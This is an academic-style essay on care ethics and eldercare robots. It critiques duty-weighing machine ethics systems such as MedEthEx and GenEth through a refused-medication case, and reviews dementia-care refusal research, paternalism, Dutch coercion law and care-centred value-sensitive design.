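In *Artificial agents, good care, and modernity* (2015), the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh writes directly about machines and proposes ten working criteria of good care. One is that carers stay within the principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. He adds that these principles mainly set negative limits and do little to define good care. MedEthEx took its three duties from the same list. By his standard, a robot that followed its rule perfectly would avoid certain wrongs, but that alone would not amount to care.

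By his other criteria, good care includes a significant amount of human contact, attention to emotions, and the involvement of relatives and friends. It also takes know-how, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, so he calls caring a craft.

Coeckelbergh does not assume human carers usually meet these criteria. He argues that modern healthcare already works like a machine, because managers divide the work into small tasks and judge it largely by cost. Drawing on Marx, he describes a nurse who does one fragment of the work and becomes machine-like. An aide who has six minutes per resident, asks twice and ticks a box marked "refused" gives the resident no more attention than EthEl does. A fair test therefore compares the robot with the care the woman would otherwise get, which may mean seeing nobody until noon.

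### Five steps and five objections

Set beside the duty-weighing reasoner, these accounts yield an objection to each step.

| What happens in the reasoner | What care ethicists can object |
|---|---|
| Designers and ethicists list the features that matter | Carers discover needs in the encounter, and needs change |
| The program gives the refusal an autonomy score | A "no" may express pain, fear, cold or being hurried |
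| It starts from a fixed set of actions | Good care often changes the manner of an act |
| It ranks actions by their scores alone | Who acts, and with what history, affects whether the act is good care |
| It carries out the highest-ranked action | Care includes how the person receives it |

Only one of these objections, Coeckelbergh's about who acts, was aimed at robots in much this form. Pirni and colleagues come close to the first objection when they argue that programmers who give a care robot general rules cannot foresee every situation. Tronto, Noddings and Mol wrote about care among people, so the remaining objections are reconstructions from their work.

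The Andersons' general answer, to add another feature, rests on a strong claim in their account of GenEth: that, from the perspective of ethics, an action is characterised "solely" by how far each ethically relevant feature is present or absent. If so, any moral difference between two actions must appear as a difference in some feature.

We can test whether an objection is to weighing itself by imagining a reasoner with a complete list of features and correct scores for all of them. If the objection no longer applies, it was only about incomplete or inaccurate inputs.

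### Needs that nobody listed

Suppose the woman has learned that when she refuses a tablet, a nurse appears on the screen. She is lonely in the mornings, and pushing the cup away gets her a conversation. A carer who sat with her for ten minutes might guess this. The value-driven robot has a duty to minimise non-interaction, but in the refusal case that Liao and colleagues worked through, every action scored 0 on that duty, so the robot would treat her only as a patient who had declined her medicine.

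The Andersons could add loneliness to GenEth's list of features. Contradictory verdicts can prompt such an addition, but an ethicist gives them only after seeing a difference between two cases. If nobody has noticed that the woman is lonely, her refusals all receive the same verdict and no contradiction appears. Even when a contradiction reveals that the list is incomplete, somebody has to pay attention to her to find out what is missing.

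Another objection is that ethicists, not the people receiving care, supply the features that GenEth weighs. Tronto insists that those who receive care must help work out what they need, and warns that the powerful tend to define needs to suit themselves. Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, likewise makes the recognition of power relations one mark of good institutional care, along with a clear purpose and care tailored to each person. A care home might well count "accepts medication promptly" as a benefit to residents when it mostly benefits the staff. But the method allows older people to enter cases and verdicts themselves, and the Andersons could adopt that change without giving up weighing.

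The objection concerns the inputs to weighing, since a hypothetical reasoner with a complete list of relevant features would escape it entirely. But no one can complete that list in advance for a particular person, whose needs will change by next month. The objection therefore still counts heavily against any robot whose makers fixed the features it weighs before it began caring for that person.

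### One score for a refusal

MedEthEx uses a patient's reasons for refusing only to determine how much the refusal counts.

The woman's sore throat shows the problem with weighing. In variant B, suppose she understands her medicine and her refusal would otherwise count as fully autonomous. Without the sore throat, calling the nurse scores 3 lower on autonomy than accepting the refusal, so the robot accepts it. If she is refusing because swallowing hurts, her refusal counts as less than fully autonomous, the gap shrinks to 2, and the robot calls. Her pain enters the calculation as a reason to take her refusal less seriously. In variant A, where the harm is too slight to score, the robot takes the cup away whether or not her throat hurts, and nobody learns about the sore throat, which may be the most important fact of the morning.

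In Noddings's example, a parent goes to the crying child before analysing the cry, and Tronto would have carers respond to the other person's position as that person expresses it. On both accounts, a carer should first relieve pain. Whether the pain also weakens the authority of a refusal is a later question, and it often doesn't need an answer, because a patient given a syrup she can swallow may no longer have a reason to refuse.

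Adding a feature works well here. An ethicist could enter a duty to relieve pain, score calling the nurse +1 on it and accepting the refusal −1, and rule that the robot should call even in variant A. GenEth would find a clause to fit, and the nurse would see the throat. The ethicist could do the same for fear, cold and being hurried. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a later medical ethics adviser whose developers took this route by drawing its input parameters from clinical cases, although they too found it difficult to turn patient autonomy and the other principles into something a computer could use.

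The Andersons' design already leaves room for finding the right scores. They describe time and probability as "meta-features", which affect the value of a feature without belonging to the principle, and assign them to other components of the system. A component that estimated the probability that a patient was in pain would fit this design. The objection to a single autonomy score is therefore that too little information goes into it. But the design moves most of the difficulty into that other component, which the principle does not cover.

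Care ethics carries its own risk here, because a carer who always looks for the reason behind a "no" may stop hearing it as an answer. Sometimes the woman is comfortable, unhurried and unafraid, and still does not want the tablet. Tronto warns that carers easily come to treat their own account of a need as definitive, and that they must respect the resistance they meet.

### Changing the manner of the act

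A good carer might warm the water, sit beside the woman, put the tablet in her hand instead of holding it out, or come back after breakfast. The value-driven robot has six actions, which include none of these. In GenEth, the ethicist enters a dilemma and two possible actions before entering any cases, so the options are chosen before anyone has said what matters about them.

Adding another feature does not help. If the designers add a duty to be gentle, the robot will also compare warning, notifying, reminding and the rest on gentleness, and will choose the least harsh of the same six actions. The designers could instead add "offer it again after breakfast" to the list of actions, and the principle would rank it without difficulty, but someone would have to think of that option in advance.

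The manner in which a robot acts is also hard to capture in a list. In Anderson and Anderson's approach, a principle sorts actions into groups of equal preference. A robot that repeats its request from the doorway and one that comes closer, uses the person's name and waits have both asked again, so the two actions rank equally unless some feature distinguishes them. Designers can treat tone, pace and posture as separate features, but on Coeckelbergh's account of know-how, a skilled carer adjusts them all at once, without choosing among described alternatives.

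This objection holds even against a reasoner with a complete list of features and perfect scores. Such a reasoner would still pick the best of the options it had, even if they were all poor, because weighing chooses among options and cannot supply them. The objection shows that weighing is incomplete, not that it is mistaken, and a designer could pair a weighing program with something better at finding options. How much the gap matters depends on how often people stop refusing when the robot changes its manner.

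Tinkering also needs a limit. Each new approach is another attempt to get her to take the tablet, and by the fifth she may feel worn down. Neither Mol's account nor Tronto's specifies how many attempts are too many. A reasoner that treated each attempt as a greater loss of autonomy than the last would stop sooner in variant A than in variant B, which is roughly what a considerate person does.

### Who is acting

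If ethical features alone characterise actions, then giving the woman a pill is morally the same act whether her daughter, a stranger or a robot does it, as long as the scores match. Most people would expect a difference, particularly with washing. The woman and her daughter have decades of history together, and a stranger washing her in exactly the same way may frighten her.

Coeckelbergh takes this as a reason to oppose some robots altogether. Machines in care are unacceptable, he writes, "if and insofar as the machines appear as agents that take over care tasks". A nurse who uses a lifting aid is still the one who cares. But when a machine seems to take her place, the person being cared for expects something from it that it cannot give. He judges a robot by how it appears to those involved. The woman's robot might be acceptable if it seems to be the nurse's way of reaching her, but not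 if it seems to be dealing with her refusal itself. He therefore rejects making artificial agents more ethical and asks people to find a better role for machines.

Designers could add a feature for trust, but GenEth works with differences between scores, so a feature with the same value for every option cancels out. Suppose anything the robot does itself scores −1 on "done by someone she trusts" and anything it hands over to her daughter scores +2. The difference between reminding and warning is 0, so the feature doesn't affect that choice, while the difference between warning and handing over is 3. The feature can therefore only push the robot towards calling someone. It could be a sensible way to choose whom to call, but it cannot make the robot's own reminder come from someone she trusts.

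Weighing itself is not at fault here. Ross's own list included duties that arise from history, such as keeping promises, returning kindnesses and making up for past wrongs. A human carer who weighed those duties would take the relationship into account. MedEthEx left them out, and although the later robot has a duty to honour commitments, in practice this means giving reminders on time. No feature can meet Coeckelbergh's part of the objection, which applies equally to a robot that follows a fixed rule without weighing anything.

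The philosopher John Danaher disagrees with Coeckelbergh. In a 2017 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argues that requiring human contact biases the question against robots. People can judge each other's inner lives only by behaviour, he says, so a robot that behaved exactly as a good carer does could fill the role. He accepts that such robots are unlikely soon, and claims instead that robots can often complement human care. That defence works for a robot that fetches and carries while the carer sits with the woman, but it is weaker for her morning, when the robot is there because the carer is not.

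Coeckelbergh's view is also hard to reconcile with Tronto's. He notes that some people would rather depend on a machine than on another person, and he thinks they deny the social side of being human. But if the woman says she would rather be washed by a machine than by a stranger, a carer who attends to her position as she expresses it has a strong reason to agree.

### After the choice

The objection that weighing ends once the robot has chosen an action is partly unfair to the Andersons. Their robot chooses again whenever its perceptions change, as when it notifies the overseer after the woman ignores a warning. In a limited sense, it responds to how she reacts to what it does.

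The robot registers compliance, but none of its ten perceptions records whether a warning upset the woman or whether the overseer opened the message. Notifying the overseer scores +1 on harm whether or not anybody acts on the message. This puts the robot in the position of the officials in Tronto's example, who have "taken care of" the mathematics lessons by assigning a teacher. If nobody answers the message in variant B, the woman is as badly off at eight in the evening as if the robot had accepted her refusal.

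Designers can fix this by adding perceptions for distress and for a reply from the nurse, and by having the robot try someone else if no reply comes. Getting the robot to learn from the patient's response is harder. If warnings humiliate her, the table will still rank a warning first the next day, until an ethicist enters a case that changes the score. On Tronto's account, the carer learns from her response whether they understood the need in the first place. The Andersons' method instead tests the robot's choices by whether they agree with the judgments of ethicists, who were not present when she responded.

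Her response cannot settle everything either. In variant B she might be content with a missed dose that will harm her by evening. Tronto's examples of care-receiving include starving children who look healthier after eating, so the concept covers more than expressed satisfaction, and a blood test could count. A reasoner with correct scores would already have allowed for all this, so the objection is about inputs and feedback. But real carers get their scores right largely by watching what happens after they act.

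### The conflicts that remain

Attention, a change of manner and a trusted person sometimes fail to resolve the disagreement. Suppose that in variant B the nurse has appeared by video, ruled out pain, suggested a different drink and waited, and the woman says she has had enough of tablets. Her wish now conflicts with her safety, and noticing more about her situation would not resolve the conflict.

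Tronto admits this. "Care involves conflict", she writes, and resolving it takes more than an instruction to be attentive, responsible, competent and responsive. Needs always exceed what carers can meet, so carers must judge between conflicting needs, using some theory of justice to separate the more urgent from the less urgent. In the case of the volunteer with the hot meal, she asks whether the next client's wait or the woman's dignity matters more, and does not answer. For guidance she turns to Aristotle's idea that the right course is a mean that depends on context, and finally to politics. She thinks problems such as paternalism can be solved only through open and equal discussion in a society that has some shared idea of need or justice. That may be right for a country or a care home, but it gives little help to whoever has to respond right away.

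So care ethicists who follow Tronto cannot reject weighing outright, because at this point the nurse has to compare the woman's wish with the harm, even if she doesn't call it weighing. They can say that the comparison comes late, that it should not be needed on most mornings, and that a robot built around it is wrong to start there.

Some may doubt that this critique needs a separate moral theory. Edwards (2009) examined three versions of care ethics in nursing and concluded that its most distinctive forms are the least plausible, while its plausible forms are neither clearly different from nor better than the four-principles approach, the source of MedEthEx's duties. Critics have also long called care ethics vague, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* lists ambiguity and parochialism among the standard criticisms.

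If Edwards is right, the Andersons still gain less than they might hope, because he was comparing theories for nurses. A nurse who works from the four principles also notices the wince, warms the water and comes back after breakfast, whether or not her theory covers these things. When a robot works from the same principles, its designers or another person must supply everything else the nurse would have brought.

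## How care ethics treats refusal between people

A robot's short list of actions matters more if people who refuse care often accept it when someone offers it differently. Researchers have tested this with human carers, mostly in nursing homes and often at bath time, and found that carers can prevent a good deal of resistance by changing how they work. Some resistance remains, so care ethicists also need to advise carers whose patients still refuse.

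### How much depends on the way care is offered

People with dementia often refuse care. In *Strategies and interventions to reduce or manage refusals in personal care* (2020), Backhouse, Dudzinski and colleagues cite studies in which 28% of nursing home residents refused care and two-thirds of family carers reported refusals at home. They use the word "refusal" only for a response to something a carer does. A person may refuse because they are in pain, hungry or uncomfortable, or because they don't understand what the carer is trying to do.

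The best-known trials concern bathing. An American team spent ten years developing gentler ways to wash people with dementia, in a programme called Bathing Without a Battle. An aide might adapt a shower to the resident's preferences, or wash her in bed with towels and a soap that needs no rinsing. Philip Sloane and colleagues tested both methods in a randomised trial, published in 2004, in nine nursing homes in Oregon and six in North Carolina. According to the Commonwealth Fund, aggressive incidents fell by 53% with the adapted shower and 60% with the towel bath. They fell by 7% in the control group, a drop that could be due to chance.

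The trial behind these percentages was small, with only 24 or 25 residents in each group, according to the evidence tables of NICE's *Dementia* (2017), a guideline for the health service in England. Residents committed about one fewer aggressive act per 15 minutes of bathing with the towel bath than with usual care (confidence interval 0.3 to 1.9), and NICE gives a similar figure for the adapted shower. Discomfort also fell with both methods. Most of the drop in aggression came from less grabbing and fewer attempted blows. The trial showed no significant difference in hitting, biting and kicking, in yelling, or in complaints.

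*Effect of the Bathing Without a Battle Training Intervention* (Gozalo, Prakash and colleagues, 2014) tested the programme under more ordinary conditions, with 240 residents in six New York nursing homes where a few trained staff taught the methods to their colleagues. Three homes began the training early and three later. Observers recorded whether the resident hit, grabbed, swore, yelled or protested during each 30 seconds of a bath. Among the 116 residents observed in all three rounds, the share of bath time with any such behaviour fell from 21.2% to 17.3%. Physical aggression alone fell from 5.1% to 3.4%, which could be due to chance.

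About half of the residents left the study before the last round, and at least 53 of them had died. Sloane, who also worked on this study, helps run a company that receives royalties for distributing the training materials. The observers agreed poorly on whether a resident was calling for help or protesting, which was the behaviour closest to a spoken refusal. Their agreement score was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

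Other researchers changed how carers talk. *A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care* (2017) describes a trial that trained nursing home staff to avoid elderspeak, the simplified and overfamiliar way some people talk to the old. The trial involved 29 staff and 27 residents in 13 homes. Residents resisted during 35.7% of the filmed care before the training and about 20% afterwards, and most of the improvement lasted for three months. For each percentage point by which staff cut their elderspeak, resistance fell by 0.43 points. The average cut was 13.6 points, which on that estimate accounts for about 6 of the 15 points by which resistance fell. Some of the rest may be a statistical effect, since extreme scores tend to move towards the average when measured again, and the residents who resisted most at the start also improved most. A far larger trial of an online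 version, the *Changing Talk Online Training (CHATO) National Trial*, was still listed as active in its registry entry in May 2026. It has 5,043 participants, according to Veeva, which republishes registry records.

Better methods do not always reduce refusals. In a trial of mouth care with 100 residents, practitioners learned to approach residents in less threatening ways, but refusals stayed as frequent as before. Yet residents were more likely to agree to mouth care beforehand, and practitioners finished it more often. The trial was one of the few studies that Backhouse and colleagues rated as strong. A person may therefore agree to care, refuse several times while receiving it, and still let someone finish.

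Results for whole institutions are also mixed. *Effects of person-centered care at the organisational-level for people with dementia* pools eight studies and finds no clear reduction in agitation. The five studies least prone to bias showed a modest reduction, but the five with the most consistent results showed almost none.

Most of these figures count resistance, such as blows, yells and protests, so a resident who has stopped protesting gets the same score as one who is content. The bathing trials are somewhat reassuring. In the first, discomfort fell along with aggression. In the second, the number of residents on antipsychotics fell from 29 to 20 among the 101 with complete records, so the calm did not come from heavier use of those drugs. But in the three New York homes that trained first, residents still called for help or protested during 17.4% of bath time after the training, compared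 with 19.5% before it.

Little of the evidence applies to a woman who lives at home and refuses a tablet. Of the 30 studies in the 2020 review, 28 took place in long-term care and one involved people living at home. Two of the 30 were about medicines. In one, scents made no difference. The other had one participant, who refused less when shown a video of a loved one asking for cooperation, but the improvement ended when the researchers withdrew the video.

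### When to come back and when to stop

Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2025), in *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals*, drew on 71 sources and 15 interviews to explain why the better methods work. They concluded that people with dementia are more likely to accept help when they trust the carer and feel safe. They advise carers to deal with pain, hunger and distress before mentioning care, and to say what they are about to do at each step so that the person can agree or refuse. A carer can offer a wash at the basin instead of a shower. She should leave and come back later if the person is not ready, and stop when asked.

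Handling refusal depends partly on details that only practice would reveal. Several sources recommended arranging the next visit before leaving, to build trust. The researchers dropped this advice after a home-care worker pointed out that arriving late, as sometimes happened, unsettled the client and cost some of that trust. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* (Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues, 2022), based on earlier interviews, found that 32 carers relied above all on knowing the person.

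The 2025 synthesis also found 16 sources suggesting that people accept care under pressure because they feel obliged to, after a carer has coaxed them, given firm commands, brought in an authority figure or carried on regardless. The researchers left pressure out of their model because they did not want to recommend it. Some of the people they interviewed thought it unacceptable. Others thought firm persuasion might be a last resort, less restrictive than sedation or physical restraint. Several thought pressure would make people less willing to accept care, and it might work once but damage trust for later visits.

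A study of conversations on hospital wards found that patients refused fewer requests when staff spoke with authority, made the request simple and made the task sound easy. In nursing homes, however, a bossy or controlling tone went with more resistance. A carer cannot tell whether she is caring well by counting refusals, because people also refuse less often when they feel unable to.

### Autonomy that depends on other people

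Whether a carer should stop when the person they care for says no depends partly on what autonomy is. Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, starts from a common definition of autonomy as making one's own decisions and carrying them out to reach one's goals. Under this definition, a carer can respect autonomy largely by not interfering. Li argues for a relational account instead.

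Relational autonomy is the view that people's ability to run their own lives depends on their relationships. The dependence is partly causal, since people learn from others how to make choices and lose confidence in their own judgment when nobody listens to them. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that a person's control over their life partly consists in how others treat them, for example in whether others ask and then wait for an answer.

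Suppose the woman cannot decide sensibly about her tablet at eight in the morning, when she has just woken and does not have her glasses on, but can at ten, with her daughter beside her to explain. A health worker who assessed her at eight might conclude that she lacked the capacity to refuse. On the relational account, the worker should also consider what would give her that capacity, and should delay the decision until ten if it can wait.

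Relational autonomy also applies to acceptance. If the woman takes her tablet because she is afraid somebody will report her, her choice is not autonomous, although a record of refusals would not show that.

The account is open to abuse. Few people have ideal relationships, so a determined carer can always put a refusal down to fear, loneliness or poor support, and dismiss it as not the person's real view. To guard against this, a carer would have to abide by a refusal while she looks for its causes.

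### Compassionate interference

In a 1999 article on coercion and autonomy, the Dutch philosopher Marian Verkerk used a relational account to defend some care that people have not asked for and may not want. She was writing about compassionate interference (*bemoeizorg* in Dutch), a form of mental health outreach for people with serious psychiatric problems who avoid services and may be neglecting themselves. An outreach worker visits uninvited, comes back after being turned away, and starts with whatever help the person will accept, such as sorting out a bill.

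Verkerk thinks the individualist view misdescribes these visits, because interference can help bring about autonomy. A man who has lost contact with everybody may also have lost much of his ability to run his life, and a worker who gains his trust may help him recover it. On the individualist view, autonomy means being left alone to decide, so interference can only reduce autonomy. Each visit then intrudes on someone who has said no, and only a large enough benefit could excuse it.

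In most of this work, the worker responds to refusal mildly, by asking again and changing the approach. Verkerk's reasoning also leaves room for coercion, but a good case for ringing someone's doorbell every week does not by itself justify holding him down to wash him. The means matter by her own argument, because force can destroy the trust that was supposed to restore his autonomy.

Her defence is also weaker for the woman with dementia. The outreach worker can hope that the man will recover and later agree that somebody should have kept calling. The woman will probably not regain the abilities she has lost. A carer can help her use those she still has, but cannot justify overriding her on the grounds that she will later be more in charge of her life.

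### The ordinary test for paternalism

Bioethicists call it paternalism when someone limits another person's choice for that person's own good. They usually distinguish two forms. In soft paternalism, the person's choice is not substantially autonomous, perhaps because she is confused or misinformed. In hard paternalism, she understands what she is choosing and somebody overrules her anyway. Soft paternalism is much easier to justify. For the hard form, Beauchamp and Childress, whose principles supplied MedEthEx's duties, set conditions that come to roughly this:

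- The person faces a significant harm that somebody can prevent.
- The action will probably prevent it.
- The benefits to the person outweigh the risks of the action.
- No reasonable alternative would leave her choice intact.
- The carer restricts her autonomy as little as the purpose allows.

The table compares this test with a care perspective like Verkerk's. The verdicts come from applying each view to the examples, and some care ethicists would dispute them.

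| Case | Ordinary test | Care perspective | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A: she is comfortable and does not want the tablet | Accept, because the harm is slight | Accept, and notice how she is later | Reasoning |
| Variant A: she refuses because her throat hurts | Accept, because nothing justifies limiting her choice | Have someone look at her throat, then offer a syrup | Verdict |
| Variant B: she does not understand what the tablet is for | Call the nurse, and do not override while the nurse can still talk to her | Call someone she trusts, and do not override | Reasoning |
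| Variant B: the nurse has explained everything and she still refuses | Accept, except perhaps in an extreme case | Accept for now, stay in touch, and perhaps raise it again | Verdict, on how long to persist |
| A man who understands his situation neglects himself and turns visitors away | Leave him alone unless the danger is grave | Keep calling to gain his trust | Verdict |

The disagreement about the sore throat is smaller than it looks. The test covers only when a carer may limit someone's choice, and a carer can ask about the woman's throat without limiting her choice. Beauchamp and Childress would also send somebody to look at it, out of beneficence.

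The ordinary view and Verkerk's differ mainly over persistence. On the ordinary view, once a competent person has refused, anyone who wants to visit and ask again must justify each visit. Verkerk shifts some of that burden to the person who wants to stop visiting, because withdrawal can be abandonment. This may be right for the man who has lost touch with everyone. It is less convincing for the woman, who has a carer, a nurse and a daughter, and could reasonably want a day when nobody mentions tablets.

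The two views largely agree on the use of force. Suppose a confused resident has soiled himself, his skin is breaking down, and he has rejected every gentler approach over several hours. A bioethicist and a care ethicist could both accept briefly washing him against his will. The bioethicist can count any loss of trust among the risks of doing so. The care ethicist would regard it as damage to the care itself, and would add that the carer still has a relationship to repair after the resident is clean.

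### Is care ethics itself paternalist?

Critics have long thought that care ethics makes it too easy for people with power to override dependent people by claiming to know what they need. Sarah Hoagland objected that Noddings took as her model a mother and child, where one properly decides for the other. Anita Silvers, a philosopher who wrote about disability, warned that an ethic of caring could prove more oppressive to disabled people than one of equality. Uma Narayan pointed out that colonial rulers had described their rule as care for the people they governed.

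In *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto treats paternalism, or maternalism, as a constant risk of care. People who need help are often in a poor position to contradict the person giving it.

The methods in the bathing trials are open to the same criticism. In *Clean, Pleasant, Governed*, Morris, McCloskey and colleagues (2026) analysed the training video for Bathing Without a Battle, which its makers sent to more than 15,000 American nursing homes. They found that the video treats cleanliness as a fixed goal and each refusal as a fault of technique, a discomfort or a symptom, so a resident can influence how staff wash her but not whether they do. In one scene a resident says she does not want a bath. The aide replies that they will give her a "wash up" instead, the resident agrees, and the narrator praises the aide's skill. Morris and colleagues also note that other researchers have criticised the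 trials for failing to protect residents' privacy or obtain their informed consent.

One reply to the charge of paternalism is that care depends on how the person receives it. Noddings held that caring is complete only when the other person recognises it as care, and the philosopher Eva Kittay has argued similarly that an act fails as care if the recipient does not accept it as care. A carer who forces a tablet on the woman would therefore not be caring for her, however good the carer's motives. This reply works against force but less well against persuasion, because the resident in the video did accept her wash.

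An analysis of the video's language cannot settle whether the aide manipulated the resident. The resident may have objected to the tub and the cold shower room, in which case a wash at the basin was a different act and a fair offer. Or she may not have wanted anybody to wash her, and the aide got past her objection by finding a different word. The aide was making an offer if she would have stopped had the resident refused the wash too, but if she would have kept looking for a better word, the resident had no real choice.

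Tronto's own reply is political. She argues that the people who receive care should help to define their needs. This could change what a care home counts as a need, and residents could insist on a right to skip a bath. But it protects a person less well when she can no longer help to define her needs, which is when refusals become most common. Care ethicists therefore have good reason to accept some fixed limits from outside their theory, as Tronto does when she keeps precepts against harm.

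Morris and colleagues say that they are not arguing against all care that people resist, but they give no way to tell which refusals should stand. They object that if carers must always adapt until the person accepts, leaving her alone never counts as good care.

### Rules of last resort

The Dutch Care and Coercion Act, in force since 2020, sets limits on care when carers and patients disagree. It applies to people with dementia or an intellectual disability, at home as well as in institutions. It classes care as involuntary if the person or her representative has not agreed to it, or if the person resists it. So if a woman struggles against being given medicine, her daughter's consent does not make the care voluntary. The kinds of care that can be involuntary include medication, food, fluids, supervision and restrictions on movement.

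Under the Act, carers may use involuntary care only to prevent serious harm, only when voluntary options have failed, and only in the least drastic form that works. These conditions closely resemble those of Beauchamp and Childress. Outside emergencies, carers must also follow a step-by-step plan in which they consult a colleague from another discipline, set a time limit, look for ways to end the measure, and bring in an outside expert if it continues. Care ethicists have particular reason to want this procedure, because it prevents the person who is most sure of what the woman needs from deciding alone.

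According to Morris and colleagues, Australia's Aged Care Act 2024 and its rules allow restrictive measures only as a last resort, in their least restrictive form and for the shortest possible time. England's care regulator also requires the least restrictive means for the shortest time.

Such rules mainly limit carers' power to override a refusal, and leave persuasion largely to their judgment. The Canadian Nurses Association's code defines the least restrictive measures as those that interfere least with a person's rights "while still achieving the desired health outcomes". A nurse who follows this definition will look for a gentler way to reach the outcome, but may not reconsider whether to pursue it.

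In variant B, carers could not meet the Dutch conditions for giving the woman her tablet by force or hiding it in her yoghurt, because the nurse can still talk to her before the harm occurs. The Act does not specify how many times the nurse may ask.

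## Care-centred value-sensitive design

Aimee van Wynsberghe proposes a method called care-centred value-sensitive design (CCVSD), which addresses ethical questions before a robot is used in care. Designers, ethicists and carers should study how care happens in a particular place, work out what a robot would change there, and then decide what to build and whether to use it. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, van Wynsberghe (2016) distinguishes this method from machine ethics because it concerns the ethics of designers, users, regulators and policy makers, not the ethics of the robots.

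### Values from care ethics

The method builds on value-sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s. They hold that using a technology promotes some values and undermines others, so designers should consider values from the beginning. A design team works out which values are at stake and for whom, studies how those people experience them, and checks which technical features support or undermine those values. Friedman's group listed thirteen values, including privacy, trust and autonomy.

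In 2011 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that these values lack a moral foundation. A team might learn that a care home's managers want speed, its residents want privacy and its nurses want time to talk, and still have no reason to put one above another. Van Wynsberghe answers with care ethics. She thinks a care robot should serve four values, which are Tronto's moral elements of attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. In her view, the values in World Health Organization guidance and nursing homes' mission statements, such as dignity and compassion, either fall under these four or resemble them.

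That answer will satisfy only people who already accept care ethics. Van Wynsberghe grants that a team could instead base its values on a theory of duties or of consequences. Her choice is easy to defend in eldercare, since hardly anyone thinks care should be inattentive or incompetent. People start to disagree when a robot improves one element of care and damages another.

### The five components and six steps

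The framework has five components. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the woman's morning.

| Component | What the team describes | The refused tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Hospital ward, nursing home or private home, and the local culture of care | Her own home, where she is alone until noon |
| Practice | Lifting, bathing, feeding, delivering and so on | Giving the morning medicine |
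| Actors | Everyone and everything involved | The woman, her carer, the nurse, her daughter, the robot |
| Type of robot | Enabling, assistive or replacement | A replacement, if it does what a carer used to do |
| Moral elements | How the four elements appear in the practice | Who notices her wince, and who does something about it |

A practice, in van Wynsberghe's sense, includes more than the task an engineer might see. Her lecture slides, *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, use bathing as an example. A nurse who draws the curtain gives the patient privacy, and one who chats while she works builds trust. She shows competence by getting the water temperature and the force of her hands right. A patient who trusts the nurse is more likely to be honest about symptoms and to take medicine. If van Wynsberghe is right, a robot that took over bathing could lead a patient to refuse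 more tablets, even if a person still brought them.

The team then works through six steps:

1. Describe the practice as it happens without the robot, by visiting the place and reading the relevant research.
2. Analyse how the four moral elements appear in it, and who has which role and responsibility.
3. Describe the robot: what it can do, what it looks like and how much human input it needs. If no prototype exists, the team imagines one.
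4. Describe the same practice with the robot in it, if possible by watching.
5. Compare the two descriptions for changes in roles, in relationships between people, in dealings between people and the robot, and in the moral elements.
6. Recommend changes to the design, to the way people introduce the robot, or to policy.

Step 2 requires the team to describe care honestly, including whether carers rush or ignore people, since a robot may be welcome precisely where care is poor. A team that starts early can change the whole interface or how much the robot does by itself, and can repeat steps 3 to 6 with each prototype. If the robot is already finished, the team can usually only make small changes or advise against using it.

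### Lifting with and without a carer's hands

Van Wynsberghe's worked example is lifting in a nursing home. She starts with the mechanical lift the home already uses and then compares two robots. RI-MAN, from Japan's Riken institute, lifts a person autonomously. HAL, from the company Cyberdyne, is an exoskeleton that a carer wears and steers while it takes much of the weight.

| Moral element | Mechanical lift | RI-MAN | HAL |
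|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | The nurse may be watching the remote control instead of the patient | Left to the robot | Shared by carer and patient |
| Responsibility | Shared by nurse and machine | Left to the robot | Shared by carer and robot |
| Competence | The machine gets angle and speed right but has no social skill | Left to the robot | Shared by carer and robot |
| Responsiveness | The nurse judges when the lift is complete | Left to the robot | Shared by carer and patient |

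Van Wynsberghe judges HAL ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes, where patients and carers need to build trust. With RI-MAN, the patient gets no human touch or eye contact, and learns to trust a machine instead of the nurse who will later bring the medicine. She leaves open the possibility that RI-MAN might suit a private home, because the ethical judgement can depend on context.

Researchers have since looked closely at how staff use ordinary lifts. For *The Interactive Enactment of Care Technologies* (Hornecker, Bischof and colleagues, 2020), one researcher worked as an intern in a care home in Weimar, Germany, for two months, and three others joined for two to six days. The team could not film residents, so they filmed two care workers lifting the researchers instead.

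Hornecker and colleagues conclude from their study of lifts used to move residents that engineers should design for a carer, a resident and a machine together, instead of for a robot alone with a person. Before raising the sling, the carer always gave the same short warning, "So! – Now going up", even in the middle of another conversation. As the sling came down, carers lifted the person's feet so that their legs would not get stuck. One researcher felt slightly sick when the lift moved them backwards towards a wheelchair they could not see. Residents with advanced dementia were sometimes frightened as they left the bed, and carers took their hands and told them it would soon be over. The lifts worked only because residents cooperated too, at least by staying relaxed in the net.

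The Weimar study supports van Wynsberghe's view that lifting is more than transport, but it complicates her comparison. She pictures a nurse who watches the remote control and does not touch the patient. In Weimar, carers using a similar machine talked to and touched the person they were lifting throughout. One filmed session in one home is too little evidence to tell which scene is typical, so a team would have to observe the practice itself, as step 1 requires.

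The two robots also differ in whether the carer has to stay with the patient. She wears HAL, so she stays, whereas RI-MAN would let her leave. Much of what van Wynsberghe dislikes about RI-MAN comes from the carer's absence, but a nurse could stand beside an autonomous lifter and hold the patient's hand, as the Weimar staff did. The worry then becomes a prediction that employers would send the nurse elsewhere, as a care home short of staff probably would.

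A resident who screams in the sling may also be refusing to be lifted. Hornecker and colleagues describe how staff calmed such residents, but do not say how staff decided whether to stop. Calming a resident, like using another word for "bath", can help a carer get past a refusal.

### The method and the refused tablet

Suppose that before the family bought the robot, a carer also came at eight each morning to give the woman her tablet. The table compares those visits with two possible robots. The first handles refusals itself by asking again and warning her. The second brings the tablet and refers every refusal to a person.

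| Moral element | Carer at eight | Robot that handles refusals | Robot that passes them on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | She may see the wince, unless she is in a hurry | It registers only that the woman refused | The nurse looks by video, or the carer asks at noon |
| Responsibility | The carer's | Unclear between maker, family and overseer | A named person's, for each medicine |
| Competence | She can try another drink, and ring the nurse about a syrup | It is punctual but can only repeat itself or warn | It is punctual, and the nurse can change the medicine |
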